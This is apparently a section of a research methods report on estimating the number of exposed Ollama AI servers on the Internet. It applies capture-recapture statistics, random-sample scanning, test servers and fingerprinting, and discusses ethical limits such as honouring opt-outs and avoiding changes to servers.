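Two scanners' lists may depend on each other in ways nobody can measure. A random sample avoids much of this problem because chance alone decides which addresses it includes. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) calls this kind of design the only sure way to make two sources independent in practice.

Lyles and colleagues proposed such a design for disease registries in 2022 and called the random sample an anchor stream. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* that the other list does not have to be representative and can combine several lists, however much they depend on each other. A survey of AI servers could therefore add same-day lists from Shodan, Censys and LeakIX to its own without modelling how they overlap.

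The fast scans should come before the slower scan, in case the slower scan prompts operators to block the team. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) similarly recommends drawing the random sample after voluntary disease testing has closed for the day, so that the sample cannot influence who volunteers.

Suppose the standing list has 12,000 servers. The team probes every port on a random 2 per cent of public addresses and finds 320 servers, of which 240 are on the list. The list therefore contains about 75 per cent of all servers, and the estimated total is 12,000 / 0.75 = 16,000. This calculation is equivalent to the two-scan formula, 12,000 × 320 / 240.

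The team also knows that it sampled exactly 2 per cent of addresses, which allows a more precise calculation. The sample contains 80 servers that are not on the list, so there should be 80 / 0.02 = 4,000 in all:

estimated total = listed servers + new servers in the sample / sampling share

standard error = √(new servers × (1 − sampling share)) / sampling share

Here the standard error is √(80 × 0.98) / 0.02, or about 443.

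| Method | Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 320 / 0.02 | 16,000 | 14,300 to 17,700 |
| Two-scan formula | 12,000 / 0.75 | 16,000 | 15,000 to 17,100 |
| Known sampling share | 12,000 + 80 / 0.02 | 16,000 | 15,100 to 16,900 |

*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared three similar methods on 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64 confirmed recurrences. Reviewers then read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, 12 of which the hospitals had already reported. All three methods gave estimates of about 160 recurrences. The intervals were 130 to 204 for a version of the known-share method, 113 to 206 for the random sample alone, and 120 to 263 for Chapman's form of the two-scan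 formula.

The two-scan formula did worst there because the hospitals' list was short. When the condition is rare, as AI servers are among Internet addresses, the formula is more precise than the random sample alone only if the list covers more than half of the population.

The estimate has to be corrected for false entries on the list. Suppose 24 of the 240 listed servers in the sample turn out to be decoys that the filter missed. Then about 90 per cent of the list is real, and the estimated total is 0.9 × 12,000 + 80 / 0.02 = 14,800. Ge and colleagues tested this correction on a simulated population with 100 true cases and a list on which 28 per cent of entries were false. With a 10 per cent sample, the ordinary estimate averaged 138 and the corrected estimate averaged 99.

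### Servers that the sample misses

Reviewers could read the records of every patient in the cancer sample. A scan gives less certain results, because an address that does not respond may have no server, a server that is switched off, or one that blocks the probe.

The team can partly check for this because it knows which listed servers have addresses in the sample. Suppose the slower scan finds only 180 of those 240 servers, and 60 unlisted ones. If it missed a quarter of each group, the two-scan formula still gives 12,000 × 240 / 180 = 16,000, but the known-share method gives 12,000 + 60 / 0.02 = 15,000. The two-scan formula is therefore safer when detection is incomplete, though its interval is slightly wider.

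It fails if most of the servers the scan misses are unlisted. The next example has 10,000 cloud servers that are always on and 6,000 home computers that are each on for six hours a day.

| | Cloud | Home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 10,000 | 6,000 | 16,000 |
| On the standing list | 9,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Found by one visit to the 2% sample | 200 | 30 | 230 |
| – of these, on the list | 180 | 15 | 195 |

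The two-scan formula gives 12,000 × 230 / 195, or about 14,150, which is 1,850 too low. Probing each sampled address at four times of day, six hours apart, would find these home computers and correct the estimate, but it would take four times as many probes.

Blocking is harder to deal with. If another 4,000 servers are in networks that block both the fast scans and the slower one, the counts in the original example don't change, so the estimate is still 16,000 when the true number is 20,000. Random sampling makes the choice of addresses independent of the list, but the slower scan still misses blocked servers even when their addresses are in the sample.

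Many research scanners are publicly known, so a network can easily use a public list to block dozens of research groups at once. *Aggressive Internet-Wide Scanners* (2023) used one such list, of 36 organisations that openly scan the Internet, and matched 7,974 scanning addresses to 29 of them over 22 months.

The team would do better to honour every refusal it knows of and ask some of the blocking networks for permission than to scan from new addresses that are not on any blocklist, which would also bypass deliberate refusals. If ten large networks agreed to let the scanner through for a day, the team could compare the results with an ordinary scan of the same networks. Networks that agree may differ from those that don't, so the comparison would give a rough estimate of how many servers are hidden by blocking.

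### Test servers

The team can also measure the detection rate directly by running its own servers. Suppose it places 100 in data centres and 100 in volunteers' homes, on a mixture of ports, and the fast scans find 97 of those in data centres and 60 of those in homes. If the same scans find 8,000 real servers in data centres and 3,000 in homes, the corrected totals are about 8,000 / 0.97 = 8,250 and 3,000 / 0.6 = 5,000, or 13,250 altogether. Applying the average detection rate of 78.5 per cent to both groups would give about 14,000, which is too high because homes account for a larger share of the test servers than of the real ones.

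The estimate of home servers is also imprecise. With 100 test servers, the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate is about 50 to 70 per cent, so there could be 4,300 to 6,000 home servers. Volunteers are likely to have better connections than average and to leave the machine on as instructed, so their servers may be easier to detect than typical ones, just as planted software defects may be easier to find than real ones. Asking some volunteers to run their servers only when they normally would would make the test more realistic.

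The team can also use the test servers to check the decoy filter. If the filter removes 10 of the 200 test servers, it probably removes some real servers too. People who run decoys could give the team the decoys' addresses in confidence, which would show how many decoys the filter misses. Whoever operates the scanner and the filter should not know the addresses of the test servers or the decoys until the results are final.

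Exposing a server in a volunteer's home has risks. Lenhard's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours, and after a week 700 to 1,000 different addresses were contacting them every day. A test server should therefore be separate from the volunteer's other devices, return only a realistic model list, refuse every other request and run only during the survey. The team should also tell other scanning organisations about the test servers afterwards, because they are decoys and 200 of them would add 2.6 per cent to a count the size of Rapid7's.

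### What the random sample costs

The slower scan requires by far the most probing. Two per cent of 3.7 billion addresses is 74 million, and scanning 65,535 ports on each takes 4.85 trillion probes, or 56 days at a million probes a second. Even one visit to each of these addresses needs about 1,300 times as many probes as scanning a single port across the whole Internet.

| Share of addresses sampled | Scanning time | Servers found | – not on the list |
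|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56 days | 320 | 80 |
| 0.5% | 14 days | 80 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 2.8 days | 16 | 4 |

The smallest sample can be collected quickly enough but is too small for a precise estimate. With only four unlisted servers, chance variation alone gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 13,100 to 22,200.

A single scan lasting 56 days would have the opposite problem, since many servers would appear or disappear before it finished. The team could divide the sample into 56 random parts, scan one part each day and compare it with a list from the same day. The result would be an average over eight weeks instead of a count for one date. *Ten Years of ZMap* mentions that the scanner generates addresses in a pseudorandom order, which makes such a split easy. More scanning machines would shorten the scan, but networks would receive the same number of probes in less time.

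Sampling some networks more heavily could reduce the amount of scanning needed. Suppose hosting companies have 5 per cent of addresses but 12,800 of the 16,000 servers, including 2,400 unlisted ones. The remaining 95 per cent of addresses have the other 3,200 servers, including 1,600 unlisted ones. The table compares three ways to allocate 14 days of scanning.

| How the team divides the probes | Servers found | 95% margin of error |
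|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all addresses | 80 | ±1,750 |
| Half on hosting companies | 648 | ±1,580 |
| 22% on hosting companies | 294 | ±1,380 |

Sending half the probes to hosting companies finds eight times as many servers as an even sample but reduces the margin of error by only a tenth. Most of the uncertainty comes from the other networks, where each unlisted server found represents hundreds of others. The best division for this example sends only 22 per cent of the probes to hosting companies. In practice, the team would have to guess the best division from a pilot study.

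The team also needs to estimate each group separately and then add the estimates, as Doerfler and colleagues explain. Combining the servers from both groups first would give hosting companies too much weight.

Faster scanning methods can help with the standing list. *Predicting IPv4 Services Across All Ports* (Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric, 2023) presents a system that learns from a small sample where other services are likely to be. It found 92.5 per cent of services with 131 times less traffic than an exhaustive scan. *Towards Better Internet Citizenship* (Klick, Lau and colleagues, 2016) reports that scanning only networks where earlier scans had found something cut traffic by 25 to 90 per cent and missed 1 to 10 per cent of hosts.

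Neither method can replace the random sample. The prediction system needs at least two responding addresses on a port to learn from, so it could miss a server its owner has hidden on an unusual port. Skipping networks with no earlier finds would also leave out the places where the list is most likely to be incomplete. Every public address needs some chance of selection, unless its owner has refused scans.

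### Recognising a server after its address changes

The modification times in Ollama's model lists, which are exact to the nanosecond, can identify a server after its address changes. The example list that Hou and colleagues printed also includes each model's digest, a code calculated from the model's contents. The digest can help confirm a match, but it does not identify a server, because everyone who downloads the same version of a model should have the same digest.

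Chance matches would matter only on machines that record time less precisely. For example, 16,000 servers with four models each would have 64,000 modification times, or about 2 billion pairs. If those times were spread evenly over a year and rounded to whole seconds, about 65 pairs would match by chance. Requiring the digest to match as well would remove most of these.

Lost matches are a bigger concern. If a server has only one model, updating that model makes the server unrecognisable, whereas a server with four models can still be recognised after one is updated. In Censys's test, the typical server that answered had only one model. The team should therefore use the address as a second clue, and use its own test servers to measure how often updates break the match.

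Cloned disk images cause false matches. A hosting company may install Ollama and a model once, then copy the whole disk for every customer, which could give 500 servers identical model times. The team can detect this by checking whether several addresses in one scan show the same times. It should keep those servers separate and match them by address, or by any models their users have added since. A few of these apparent clones would be single machines with two addresses, and this rule would count them twice.

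Intruders have also marked servers by adding entries to their model lists. KIberblick reports that 3,091 of the 7,675 servers in Rapid7's November scan had entries with names such as "zzvitals-beacon" or "verif_sys". Some names included the server's own IP address. If that address differs from the server's current one, the server has probably moved since the intruder made the entry. Some marks dated from June, so they had lasted about five months.

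These marks look like the tags that ecologists put on animals, but they cannot give a population estimate by themselves. The two-scan formula needs the number of servers that the intruder originally marked, and only the intruder knows that. The November data omits servers that have since closed or deleted the entry.

Traces left by different intruders do not make good independent lists either. KIberblick gives the number of servers with each of five kinds of trace. If the traces were independent, about 5,400 servers would have at least one, but only 4,209 had any sign of an intruder. The traces therefore tend to occur on the same servers, either because some servers attract more intruders or because one intrusion leaves several traces.

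### Limits on what researchers should do

A research team should not add its own marks to servers, even though an open Ollama server lets strangers create entries. Doing so would change someone else's computer without permission, which is illegal in many countries. Rapid7 advises owners to treat an unexplained entry as a sign of compromise, so a harmless research tag could lead someone to disconnect a server, replace its passwords and reinstall everything. The marks would also spoil the survey, because marked servers would become less likely to appear in later scans.

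The team should not send prompts either. The answers to Censys's test questions revealed that some servers had religious or mental health purposes. That information may be useful, but the team doesn't need it to produce a count.

Even a model list can reveal private information. Names may include a username or a company project, and modification times would let the team follow a home computer from one address to the next. The team could check the list for locally stored models, use a secret key to turn each digest and modification time into a code, and delete the original list. They would have to keep the same key for the whole survey so that the codes still match from month to month. Destroying the key afterwards would make it much harder for anyone to link the codes to a particular server.

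The team could warn the owners of open servers as soon as each monthly cluster and its random sample are complete, and record which servers it warned. Warning them during a cluster would change the population while the team was counting it, and waiting until the end of a year-long study would leave people exposed for months. The warnings would cause more servers to close before the next month, so the survival rate would no longer describe what happens without warnings.

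Sampled addresses would receive far more probes than usual, and some owners would see this as an attack. Each scanning machine should have a web page that explains the study and how to opt out. The team should also spread its probes of each network over the whole scan and sample no more addresses than it needs.

### What the survey should publish

In the original example, the team has seen 12,080 different servers, counting the 12,000 on the list and 80 new ones. If the team has removed decoys and duplicates, that is the minimum without any statistical assumptions. If the remaining dependence is positive, as shared blocking would suggest, a reasonable statistical minimum is about 15,000, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval.

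The main estimate should appear next to others that assume different amounts of dependence, using the odds-ratio method:

| Odds ratio between the list and the sample | Servers on neither | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 3,920 | 16,000 |
| 1.5 | 5,880 | 17,960 |
| 2 | 7,840 | 19,920 |

An odds ratio of 2 corresponds to about 4,000 blocked servers. The team should say which ratio it considers most plausible and why, citing evidence from its test servers and any networks that gave permission. It should also choose its range before the scan, so that it can't pick a range that makes the result look precise.

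The published results would need enough detail for other researchers to repeat the calculation, including the number of servers seen once, twice and so on, the overlap between locations, the detection rate for each type of test server, and the totals before and after removing decoys. None of this requires publishing server addresses.

The results should also list what the survey excluded, with numbers where possible. The team can count the relays it removed and the addresses whose owners opted out. It should state that the estimate does not include local-only laptops, private company networks, tunnels or IPv6-only servers, and that the scans provide no information about how many of these there are.
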